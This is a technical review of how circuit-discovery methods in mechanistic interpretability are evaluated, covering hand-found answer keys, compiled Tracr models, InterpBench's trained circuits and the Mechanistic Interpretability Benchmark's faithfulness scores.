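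They demonstrated the consequence for answer keys on the two Tracr models. One of these computes, at each place in a list, what proportion of the items so far are the letter x. An edge from the input to an attention head carries only the items' positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling this edge changes nothing, while setting it to zero destroys information the model uses. Conmy and colleagues included it in their key and then scored searches that used resampling. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders kept only the edges that matter under resampling, ACDC, HISP and subnetwork probing all recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly. (They had also changed HISP and subnetwork probing to score edges instead of nodes.)

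The same problem could have the opposite effect on IOI. The studies behind the hand-found IOI circuit replaced activations with averages or with values from corrupted prompts, so the circuit should lack the parts that determine that the next word is a name. A search with zero ablation should find those parts and lose points for including them. That may explain some of the drop in ACDC's IOI score when it used zero ablation.

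### The worst prompts

An average can hide prompts on which a circuit fails completely. To find such prompts, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) ran the three circuits on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task and ranked the pairs by the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. All the prompts came from the ordinary templates for each task, and none were optimised.

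They did this twice. In one version, they paired each clean prompt with its usual kind of corrupted prompt, so an IOI pair, for example, differed only in the names. In the other, any clean prompt could be paired with any corrupted one.

| Task | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | usual | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI | free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Greater-Than | usual | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
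| Greater-Than | free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | usual | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

The percentiles are more reliable than the maximums. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a bound on the percentiles that depends only on the binomial distribution. With 1,282 independent samples, for example, the sample's 96th percentile has a 95 percent chance of being at or above the true 95th. The bound does not cover the maximum, so worse prompts than those sampled may exist.

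They prefer the free pairing, on the grounds that the mechanism Wang and colleagues describe doesn't depend on the place or the object. That makes it a reasonable test of the explanation. But it is a harsh test of the hand-found circuit, because a new set of corrupted prompts also changes the task. The usual pairing is fairer for that purpose.

The IOI circuit still fails badly on some prompts with the usual pairing. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model outputs "Stephen", but the circuit outputs "Jacob" with high confidence, which is the mistake it is supposed to prevent. In the free pairing, prompts about a kiss or a necklace did especially badly, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. However, they haven't identified these parts, and the dataset has only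 eight objects, one of which, the basketball, also appears among the worst cases. The searches by Conmy and colleagues used IOI prompts about a bottle of milk, so they had little chance of finding such parts. A search on more varied prompts might find them and score lower because they aren't in the hand-found circuit.

Seven of the ten worst Docstring pairs in the free pairing share one corrupted prompt, which has an argument named "file". In all seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", although the clean prompt doesn't contain it. Something outside the circuit evidently carries argument names to the output. The Greater-Than circuit performed best, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst free pairs.

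### Statistical tests of six circuits

A circuit that matches its model imperfectly might still be the best available description. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a correct circuit into three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On each prompt, compare the circuit's task score with the model's. If the two are equivalent, each should win about half the time. A circuit fails if the data rule out a winning share between 40 and 60 percent.
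- **Independence.** Ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the scores of the remainder should be unrelated to the full model's scores across prompts. The test compares the actual dependence with the dependence after shuffling the scores.
- **Minimality.** Add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change in score. Many repetitions show how much an irrelevant edge typically matters. A circuit fails if the data show that any of its own edges doesn't beat 90 percent of these.

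They applied the tests to the three hand-found circuits, the two Tracr circuits, and an induction circuit in the two-layer model that Conmy and colleagues had used for their reset-network test.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |
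| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the Docstring circuit is minimal. The main results list it as minimal, but an appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as minimal and reports that fewer than half of the Docstring edges matter significantly more than random ones.

The induction circuit had the best result for a trained model, but it came from an ACDC run with zero ablation rather than being found by hand. ACDC removes edges that have little effect, so it is unsurprising that the circuit passed the minimality test. It also passed the independence test, but this means only that the test found no dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test would miss a dependence.

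Equivalence is a demanding standard, because a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail it completely. The IOI circuit beat the model on 24 percent of prompts, and the other three circuits from trained models did so on 3 to 10 percent. All four did well in looser tests against random circuits. The IOI circuit has about 3 percent of the model's edges, yet it was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent of the edges. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model, so the hand-found circuits clearly contain much of the mechanism.

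They also contain many unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues removed edges one at a time, starting with the least important, and could discard about half of the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. If a search ranked only the necessary half of the Greater-Than circuit first and put everything else in random order, its recovery AUC would average 0.75, below the 0.853 that ACDC scored, even though it would have made no real mistake about which edges are needed.

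### One behaviour, many circuits

Removing the superfluous edges would produce a better answer key only if a behaviour has a single circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this by running ACDC repeatedly on the same task in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, after which the model should produce the target. The corrupted version replaces the repeated words with other random ones.

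They drew the words from four bands according to how often each word occurs in the training data, plus a mixed control, and made three fresh datasets for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band differed in almost as many of their edges as circuits from different bands, so the large differences between bands are weak evidence that the models handle rare and common words differently. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5 percent of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6 percent.

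These differences had almost no effect on how well the circuits worked. A circuit worked about as well on another dataset from the same band as on its own, with accuracy ratios from 0.990 to 1.017. Edges that appeared in only one condition's circuit improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own band. In every model except the smallest, edges found in at least three of the five conditions accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. A smaller replication with subject–verb agreement gave similar results for these shared edges and for transfer between bands.

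To check whether the tests could have detected different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers in which one token determines whether the model copies a word from the prompt or recalls it from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21 percent, compared with 79 percent for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the method can find separate mechanisms where they exist.

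This could greatly affect recovery scores. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 Small, and its same-band circuits had 58.9 percent of their combined edges in common. Two such circuits of equal size would each contain about 74 percent of the other's edges. If ACDC were scored against an earlier run of itself, it would miss about a quarter of the "right" edges, and about a quarter of the edges it found would count as wrong, even though both circuits work. The GPT-2 keys may be less affected because they connect whole groups of heads and so include many of the alternative routes, but Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test them.

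They also found that keeping all the outgoing edges of a circuit's components, instead of only the chosen edges, can make a circuit look far better. For the edges common to all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues measured their 87 percent on IOI by ablating whole heads, so it is only weak evidence about whether the individual edges in the key are right.

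### When an imperfect key is good enough

A defender of the answer keys can accept all of this and still use them for their purpose, which is to compare search methods. Ranking methods with a flawed key gives the correct order as long as the key's errors don't favour any of them.

For full rankings, a short calculation supports this. Let a be the share of edges in the key that don't belong there, and b the share of edges outside the key that do. Suppose the errors are unrelated to how a method ranks edges, apart from whether each edge truly belongs. Then

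measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

If half of the key's edges are superfluous and nothing is missing, two methods with true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.80 would score 0.725 and 0.65. The better method still scores higher, but the gap is halved. The methods keep their order whenever a and b add up to less than 1, which should be true even of a poor key.

The weak point is the assumption that errors in the answer key are unrelated to the methods, and this assumption fails on the Tracr models. With resampling, the AUCs on the list-reversing model were 0.577 for HISP, 0.200 for ACDC and 0.193 for subnetwork probing, so HISP appeared much better than the other two. That lead disappeared with the key that matched the ablation, where all three scored 1. Part of the change for HISP and subnetwork probing may come from their conversion to edges, but this doesn't explain the change for ACDC,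 which scored edges from the start.

Superfluous edges in the hand-found circuits probably also bias the comparison. They favour EAP, which tends to keep edges that do similar work, over ACDC, which tends to cut them. About half of the edges in the hand-found Greater-Than circuit seem to be superfluous. Missing edges can hurt whichever method is most sensitive. For example, ACDC's better Docstring circuits lose points for including edges that the original researchers never found. Because researchers found the circuits by patching, a method that works on a different principle may also lose points for finding what patching misses.

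The reply is therefore strongest for large gaps between methods that use the same ablation as the key and aim for the same kind of circuit. It is much weaker for ACDC's lead of 0.046 over subnetwork probing on IOI, or for comparisons between zeros and corrupted activations. Models built to contain a known circuit remove some of the doubt about the labels. For GPT-2 Small, researchers can score existing search results against several defensible keys, such as versions with and without most of the MLP edges, and see whether the ranking of the methods changes.

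## Models built to contain a known circuit

Researchers can avoid some of the doubts about hand-found circuits by writing an algorithm first and then building a transformer that implements it. That way, they know which components should form the circuit before any search begins. They can use a compiler to set the weights directly, or train a network under a penalty that ties each step of the algorithm to a chosen component.

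### From a three-step program to ten edges

Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, is the compiler. It takes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations all have a counterpart in a transformer. Conmy and colleagues tested their search methods on two such programs. The first reads a list of letters and gives, at each position, the proportion of items so far that are the letter x. For the list a, x, b, x, the right output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. The program has three steps:

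1. For each item, record 1 if it is an x and 0 if it is not.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the recorded values over the selected positions.

Tracr gives each variable in the program its own dimensions of the residual stream. Step 1 treats every item separately, so it becomes an MLP layer. Steps 2 and 3 move information between positions, so together they become an attention head. The head's query and key select the positions, and its value supplies the numbers to average. Tracr then computes weights that perform each operation and places the operations in layers. Within a layer, attention comes before the MLP, so step 1's MLP goes in the first layer and the head goes in the second. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP are unused.

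This layout implies eight edges. The tokens feed the MLP, and the MLP feeds the head's value. The positions feed the query and the key. The query, key and value each feed the head's output, which feeds the model's output. The answer key has ten edges, so this reading of the program doesn't account for two of them.

The second program reverses a list, turning 0, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 0. The compiled model has three layers. It computes the length of the list, subtracts each position from that length to find which item belongs there, and uses a head to fetch the item. Its answer key has 15 edges.

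### Perfect with zeros, poor with corrupted activations

Conmy and colleagues scored each search by the area under its ROC curve, as they did for the circuits found by hand. The edge scores were as follows:

| Program | Ablation | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion | corrupted activations | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 |
| Proportion | zeros | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.829 |
| Reversal | corrupted activations | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 |
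| Reversal | zeros | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.801 |

When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it recovered both circuits exactly. It also did so in a finer graph that splits the model into single neurons and single dimensions of the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, using zeros made ACDC much worse.

Zero is a special value in a Tracr model's compiled weights, most of which are exactly zero. An edge that the program doesn't use has no effect on the answer, so setting it to zero changes nothing, and ACDC removes it at any threshold. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, zero is an arbitrary value.

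With corrupted activations, ACDC misses edges that carry the same value in every prompt, the problem that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in these answer keys. The corrupted prompt for each list was another list from the same set. Suppose all the lists to be reversed have the same length. Then the length, the positions and the results of the subtraction are the same for every list. Only three edges carry values that vary: from the tokens to the last head's value, from that value to the head's output, and from the head to the model's output. Cutting any of the other 12 edges in the key changes nothing, so ACDC removes them however low the threshold is. A sweep that finds at most 3 of the 15 edges gives a curve that stays flat at 0.2, and the pessimistic rule for filling gaps gives an area of exactly 0.200.

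Conmy and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They write that they randomised the position embeddings in the corrupted runs because ACDC otherwise missed every component that depends only on position. If the randomisation had worked in the reversal sweep, those edges should have mattered and the score should have been higher. The score of 0.200 fits a sweep without randomisation. The same explanation doesn't fit the other program, where four of the ten edges carry something that varies, so the score without randomisation would be 0.4 instead of 0.679.

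The paper's text also contradicts its table. In the main discussion, Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC had a higher AUC than both other methods on IOI, Greater-Than and list reversal, and conclude that it is the best algorithm overall. That passage is about results with corrupted activations, but for those the table lists an AUC on list reversal of 0.200 for ACDC and 0.577 for HISP. The claim about list reversal is true only when activations are replaced with zeros.

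Edge Pruning, a 2024 method that learns a mask over edges by gradient descent, also recovered the circuits of both compiled programs perfectly. This is a useful check, because a search that fails on a ten-edge circuit with exact weights probably has a bug or an unsuitable setting. But once several methods have reached the maximum score, researchers can't use these two programs to tell which method is better.

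### Training a circuit into a network

A larger concern is that compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that compiled models have mostly zero weights and activations, never store two variables in the same space, and use only a small part of their capacity. Tuning a search method on such models might make it worse on trained ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore train a network by gradient descent but control which of its parts carry out the program.

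These models build on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. IIT needs a program with known internal steps, here a compiled Tracr model, and a map from each step to a component of the network. Training takes two inputs, a base b and a source s, and a randomly chosen step of the program. It runs the program on b but gives that step the value it would have on s. It also runs the network on b, replacing the matching component's activation with its activation on s. The loss penalises any difference between the program's output and the network's, so the component has to carry the same information as the step it stands for.

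This leaves the other components unchecked. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the network adds the outputs of its three nodes, which are 3x + 2, x and −x. The last two cancel, so the network's output is always correct. With base input b = 1 and source input s = 4, replacing the circuit node's output on b with its output on s gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14. The program also gives 14 for an input of 4, so IIT detects no error. But making the same swap at the second node gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5, so that node affects the output even though the known circuit excludes it.

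Geiger and colleagues argued that a network with zero IIT loss meets a precise mathematical definition of faithfully implementing its program. On his own page about InterpBench, Rohan Gupta replies that the definition they cite also covers changes to components outside the circuit, but the IIT loss never tests those changes.

The remedy, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), adds a penalty for exactly those changes. One round of training uses three losses:

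- **Interchange loss.** Swap a circuit component in the network and the matching step in the program, and compare the two outputs.
- **Strictness loss.** Swap a component outside the circuit, and compare the network's output with the correct answer for b.
- **Behaviour loss.** Run the network on b with no swap, and compare its output with the correct answer.

The second loss trains the network to give the right answer for b regardless of what the outside component would have done on s. Gupta and colleagues gave this loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the program, and the other losses a weight of 1. Gupta writes that they also considered freezing the outside weights and blocking their gradients, but that neither worked as well.

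The trained networks have more parts than the program needs. Compiled models usually have one or two heads per layer, and the trained versions have up to four. Each compiled head is matched to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and the rest should end up having no effect. For the main models, training continued until the network passed every interchange test and every strictness test on a validation set, which usually took one to eight hours on one graphics processor.

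### The collection

InterpBench began with 17 models, and the latest version, revised in October 2025, has 86. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 write 26 of the programs and took the other 59 from an existing collection called TracrBench. The GPT-4 programs include ones that count letters, remove repeated items and detect spam by keyword. Many of the TracrBench programs apply one function, such as square or cosine, to each number in a list, so the newer models add more to the benchmark's size than to the variety of its circuits.

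The last model performs a simplified version of IOI. Its circuit has three steps in place of Wang and colleagues' seven classes of heads. The first finds the position of a repeated name, the second passes this on, and the third raises the logits of all names except the repeated one. The network has six layers with four heads each, and each step of the program corresponds to a whole layer, so this model can't test whether a method finds the right head within a layer. (MIB has a constructed IOI model too.)

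### Whether the network uses the intended circuit

A model can pass the training tests even if its labels are wrong, so Gupta and colleagues ran further checks on the 16 main Tracr models. They first swapped one component at a time and counted how often the output changed, using a threshold of 0.05 for programs that output a number. In 11 of the 16 models, swapping any circuit component changed the output almost every time. Swapping components outside the circuit almost never changed the output in any of the 16. The IIT models, trained without the strictness loss, often failed this check.

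They then repeated the test with averages and with zeros, which the training had not used. They also replaced all the components outside the circuit with averages at once. The table gives six examples.

| Program | Largest effect of one outside component, swapped | Same, set to zero | Accuracy with all outside components averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Open minus closed brackets | 0% | 100% | 53% |
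| Copy the input | 1% | 0% | 63% |
| Remove repeats | 0% | 7% | 83% |
| Detect spam | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Classify emojis | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Replacing a single circuit component's activation with its average usually changed the output less often than swapping it did, and doing the same to a component outside the circuit changed almost nothing. Setting activations to zero, however, revealed outside components that do affect the output. This can happen because the strictness loss requires only that an outside component's effect be the same for every input. The component can add a constant that the rest of the network relies on, and zeroing it removes that constant. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. A fair test on InterpBench should therefore use corrupted activations or averages, whereas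 zeros suit the original answer keys for the compiled models.

The last column, which shows accuracy when only the circuit is active, is more worrying. Half of the 14 models that output categories keep at least 90 percent accuracy, but three fall below 75 percent. The proportion model, a trained version of the program that ACDC recovered perfectly in compiled form, gets nothing right within the tolerance of 0.05. Its accuracy rises to 29 percent with a tolerance of 0.1 and 84 percent with 0.25, but the right answers lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is large.

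Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops to the ablation. Averaging many components at once can put the network in a state that no real input produces, and natural models have the same problem. They may be right, but the training method makes another explanation possible. The strictness loss for these models swapped only one outside component at a time. If either of two outside components is enough to produce an effect, like the inputs to an OR gate, both would pass every test because the other was still in place. Gupta and colleagues later changed the loss to guard against this. For the 69 newer models, it swaps a random set of outside components together, and each component has a 50 percent chance of being included. However, the published scores for search methods come from the older models.

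The edge labels are slightly less reliable than the node labels because training swaps whole components, not single edges. Swapping a component can reveal an unwanted direct path around it, but only indirectly. Training also doesn't specify whether a head should work through its query, key or value, so Gupta and colleagues merged the three before scoring. Finding any part of a head therefore counts as finding the head.

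### How the search methods scored

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG with ten steps, subnetwork probing, and a version of subnetwork probing that learns a mask over edges instead of nodes. They computed an edge-level AUC for each method on each model. The table compares the methods in pairs. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen score from the first method is higher than one from the second, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no difference.

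| First method | Second method | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| ACDC | subnetwork probing (nodes) | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| ACDC | subnetwork probing (edges) | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| ACDC | EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | EAP | 0.0006 | 0.89 |
| Subnetwork probing (edges) | EAP | 0.00003 | 0.89 |

The paper names the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated samples, but the p-values don't fit that test. With 16 scores per method, an effect size of 0.54 would give a p-value of about 0.7, not 0.028. The p-values look like results of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods model by model and suits the design better because every method ran on the same models. The smallest p-value that test can give for 16 pairs is 2/2^16, or 0.00003, which is the figure in the last row. If the paper did use the signed-rank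 test, the edge version of subnetwork probing beat EAP on all 16 models.

ACDC's advantage over node-level subnetwork probing is convincing, and clearer than its narrow lead on GPT-2 Small. Part of it may come from the scoring, which includes every edge between two selected nodes. When subnetwork probing selects edges itself, the difference almost disappears. The p-value of 0.028 is also weak evidence, because Gupta and colleagues made ten comparisons and one of them could easily fall below 0.05 by chance. They describe EAP-IG as equal to ACDC because the test found no significant difference, but 16 models are too few to rule out a modest one. Every method except EAP beat ACDC on a program that checks whether a word's length is odd or even.

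EAP came last, even though it had beaten ACDC on two of the three hand-found circuits. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the trained models, possibly because training had continued until the models made no errors. This matches the saturation problem that EAP-IG was designed to reduce, and EAP-IG's much better scores support the explanation that saturation hurt EAP. Shrinking every gradient equally wouldn't change the ranking of edges, so saturation must affect some edges more than others.

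It is unclear how far EAP's failure carries over to language models. GPT-2 Small is rarely certain of the next word, so its outputs should be less saturated than those of a network trained to perfect accuracy on one small task. The result is a good reason to prefer EAP-IG, which takes only a few times as much compute, but it is not a good reason to dismiss EAP's results on GPT-2.

### How natural the trained models are

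To test how realistic the compiled and SIIT networks were, Gupta and colleagues also trained networks on the same tasks in the ordinary way, without controlling their circuits. For the proportion program, they compared the distributions of weights in one MLP matrix. The KL divergence was 6.87 between the ordinary and compiled networks, and 0.16 between the ordinary and SIIT networks.

In a second comparison, they ran ACDC on each network at a range of thresholds, replaced the output of each component it rejected with its average, and recorded how accuracy changed with the threshold. Over five programs, the results for ordinary networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with those for SIIT networks and 0.57 with those for compiled ones. The correlation with IIT networks was higher, at 0.86, so the strictness loss may make the networks slightly less realistic while making their labels more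 reliable.

The difference also affects recovery scores. ACDC's AUC was at least as high on the compiled model as on the trained one for all but five programs when scored on edges, and for all but very few when scored on nodes. Results on compiled models therefore tend to overstate how well ACDC would do on a trained network, even one that implements the same program.

These comparisons show only that SIIT models resemble other tiny networks trained on one task. Gupta and colleagues report some evidence that these models differ greatly from language models. In GPT-2 Small, with the first MLP layer left out, swapping a component of the hand-found IOI circuit had an average effect of 0.028, compared with 0.009 for a component outside it. A quarter of the circuit's components had effects of 0.008 or less, which is typical of components outside it. In most InterpBench models, the average effects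 are close to 1 inside the circuit and 0 outside it. Separating circuit components from the rest is therefore much easier in those models than in GPT-2 Small.

Each InterpBench model also contains only one circuit. A language model's components take part in many behaviours at once, so a search has to pick out the edges used for one behaviour from those used for others. Gupta and colleagues suggest training several circuits into the same model, which would directly test whether a search can do this.

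Gupta has since become pessimistic about extending the approach. He writes that getting it to work took far too long even on Tracr programs, and that the number of interventions needed to check everything grows exponentially. With 30 components outside the circuit, for example, there are about a billion possible sets to swap.

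## What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark adds

Tests against known circuits are limited in practice to small models and a few simple tasks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, mostly doesn't use known circuits. Its main scores measure how well the circuits a method finds reproduce the model's behaviour, which researchers can measure on any task and in any model they can run. MIB provides a known circuit for only one of its five models, a network trained to contain a specified IOI circuit.

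This applies to MIB's circuit localization track. A separate track tests whether methods can find where a model stores an intermediate quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

### Four tasks and four language models

Mueller and colleagues chose two tasks that researchers had already studied extensively, IOI and arithmetic, and two that they had not. They use a model on a task only if it gets at least 75 percent of the answers right, which leaves these combinations:

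| Task | What the model has to do | Models | Private test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | name the indirect object | GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama-3.1 8B | 1,000 for each operation |
| Multiple choice | pick the colour of an object that the prompt has just described | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 50 |
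| ARC | answer school science questions with four options | Gemma-2 (easy set), Llama-3.1 (easy and challenge sets) | 1,188 easy, 586 challenge |

The largest model, Llama-3.1 8B, has nearly 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. No one has found a full circuit by hand for most of these combinations, so the earlier kind of test would be impossible for them.

MIB pairs every prompt with a fixed corrupted version, so researchers can't improve a score by picking an easier one. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the corrupted activations push the model towards the opposite answer. The corrupted IOI prompts that Hanna and colleagues used instead left the model with almost no preference between the two names.

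Researchers enter the public leaderboard by uploading either a score for every edge or a set of ready-made circuits. The organisers test both kinds of submission on private prompts. The private IOI prompts contain names and objects that are not in the public data, so a circuit that depends on particular names would do badly.

### Faithfulness, and how MIB measures size

Faithfulness places a circuit on a scale between an empty circuit and the full model. Arad and colleagues write it as

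f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer that fits the corrupted prompt, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every edge carries corrupted activations. A circuit that does no better than the empty one has a faithfulness of 0, and one that matches the full model has a faithfulness of 1. Nothing stops the value from going above 1 or below 0.

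The choice of corrupted prompts affects what faithfulness values between 0 and 1 mean. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on an IOI prompt and the empty circuit has a logit difference of −4, because the corrupted activations make the incorrect name more likely. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 then has a faithfulness of 0.5, although it gives both names the same logit.

Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so the faithfulness of a single circuit is weak evidence about the method that found it. MIB therefore measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent. Researchers submit circuits for the first nine sizes, and the last is the full model, whose faithfulness is 1 by definition.

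Methods that select nodes or single neurons need a common unit of size with those that select edges. MIB uses a weighted edge count:

|C| = Σ over edges (u, v) in C of ( neurons of u in the circuit / all neurons of u )

Here a neuron means one dimension of a component's output. Including a whole node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including one of its neurons counts as including a small fraction of each edge. In the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 Small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, and a head in the last layer has two. One first-layer head therefore counts as 1.3 percent of the model, which exceeds four of the ten circuit sizes. A method that selects edges could instead include 409 useful edges from many heads. Mueller and colleagues found that edge-level circuits did better than node-level ones, and this way of counting may be part of the reason.

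### CPR and CMD

People mean two things by "the circuit for a task", according to Mueller and colleagues. One is the part of the model that performs the task well. The other is the smallest part that behaves as the model does, including its mistakes. They define a score for each, and both summarise faithfulness over all circuit sizes:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, for k from 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ | 1 − f(C_k) | dk, for k from 0 to 1

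C_k is the circuit that contains a fraction k of the model's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best.

Take a method with only four circuits, at sizes 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, where size 0 stands for a circuit so small that its share of the edges rounds to nothing. Their faithfulness is 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 1. For each interval, multiply its width by the average of the values at its two ends:

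CPR = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.91

The distances from 1 are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, so

CMD = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.09

CPR and CMD add up to 1 whenever faithfulness never exceeds 1, and in that case one score would be enough. Suppose instead that the second faithfulness value is 1.4 rather than 0.8, so that the circuit with a tenth of the edges favors the right answer more strongly than the model does. Both scores then rise, CPR to 1.06, which is better, and CMD to 0.14, which is worse.

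IOI circuits easily overshoot the full model's performance if they leave out the negative name movers. MIB ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so a method's CPR and CMD don't generally describe the same circuits.

### Where the weight falls

Seven of MIB's ten sizes are at or below 10 percent of the model, which suggests a close look at small circuits. The scores weight them very differently. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, write out CPR as the same kind of sum as in the example, with the width of each interval measured on an ordinary linear scale. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, describe both CPR and CMD as linear in size. The range from 0 to 10 percent then makes up a tenth of the total. Each measured size gets half of the interval on either side of it, which gives these weights:

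| Circuit size | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% (six sizes together) | 7.4% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% (the full model) | 25% |

A quarter of the score comes from the full model, where every method has a faithfulness of 1. Arora and colleagues point out that a random ordering of edges therefore gets a CPR of about 0.25. By the same arithmetic, any ranking whose circuits do nothing until every edge is included gets a CMD of about 0.75, and random rankings score between 0.68 and 0.75 on MIB's tasks. So even half of GPT-2's edges, chosen at random, reproduce almost none of its IOI behaviour.

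The weights also make good CMD scores less informative than they look. Suppose one method finds a perfectly faithful IOI circuit with 32 of GPT-2 Small's edges. Another method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 2 percent of the edges, then 1 from 5 percent (about 1,600 edges) upwards. The first method has a CMD of 0 and the second has a CMD of 0.03. EAP and both versions of EAP-IG also score 0.03 on this task. Their faithfulness presumably rises at smaller sizes than in this example, but the score can't show where. That matters a great deal to a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to study.

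### The one column with an answer key

Faithfulness has another drawback. The best and worst possible scores for a real model are hard to determine because no one knows what a perfect search would return. Mueller and colleagues therefore added the fifth model, a network trained to contain a specified IOI circuit, following InterpBench's method. They know which edges are right in this network, so they can compute an AUC.

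The table shows the AUC on that model alongside the CMD on GPT-2 Small's IOI task. All the CMD figures use corrupted activations in the final evaluation, regardless of what the method used during its search.

| Method | AUC, constructed model | CMD, GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, searching with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
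| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which learns a mask over edges, has an AUC of 0.74. Information flow routes, a 2024 method by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita, works back from the output and keeps the edges that supply a large share of each node's input. It uses no patching.

The methods rank very differently on CMD and AUC. Exact edge patching has the best CMD in the table and the worst AUC, below the random ranking. Information flow routes ties with EAP-IG (inputs) on AUC, but its circuits in GPT-2 Small are much less faithful. Searching with averages instead of corrupted activations gives EAP a slightly higher AUC and a CMD almost ten times as large. The CMD gap is partly due to the evaluation, which favors searches that use the same ablation as the test.

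Exact patching's poor AUC of 0.28 is probably not just due to a small sample of prompts, which is one explanation that Mueller and colleagues offer. They used fewer prompts because the method is slow, and this does make the scores noisier, but noise pulls an AUC towards the value for a random ranking, which is 0.44. Exact patching also reached a CMD as low as 0.02 on GPT-2 Small, and EAP, which only estimates what exact patching measures, reached an AUC of 0.73.

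The AUC of 0.28 may have a systematic cause. If the AUC uses signed scores, reference edges whose removal helps the right answer would rank at the bottom. So would edges that back each other up, like the inputs to an OR gate. These explanations are guesses, and the result also depends on how the AUC is computed. The curve is based on only ten circuit sizes, which leaves large gaps between points. Joining the points with straight lines gives a random ranking an average AUC of 0.5, while the pessimistic steps that Conmy and colleagues used would give it only 0.32. With those steps, 0.28 would be close to chance.

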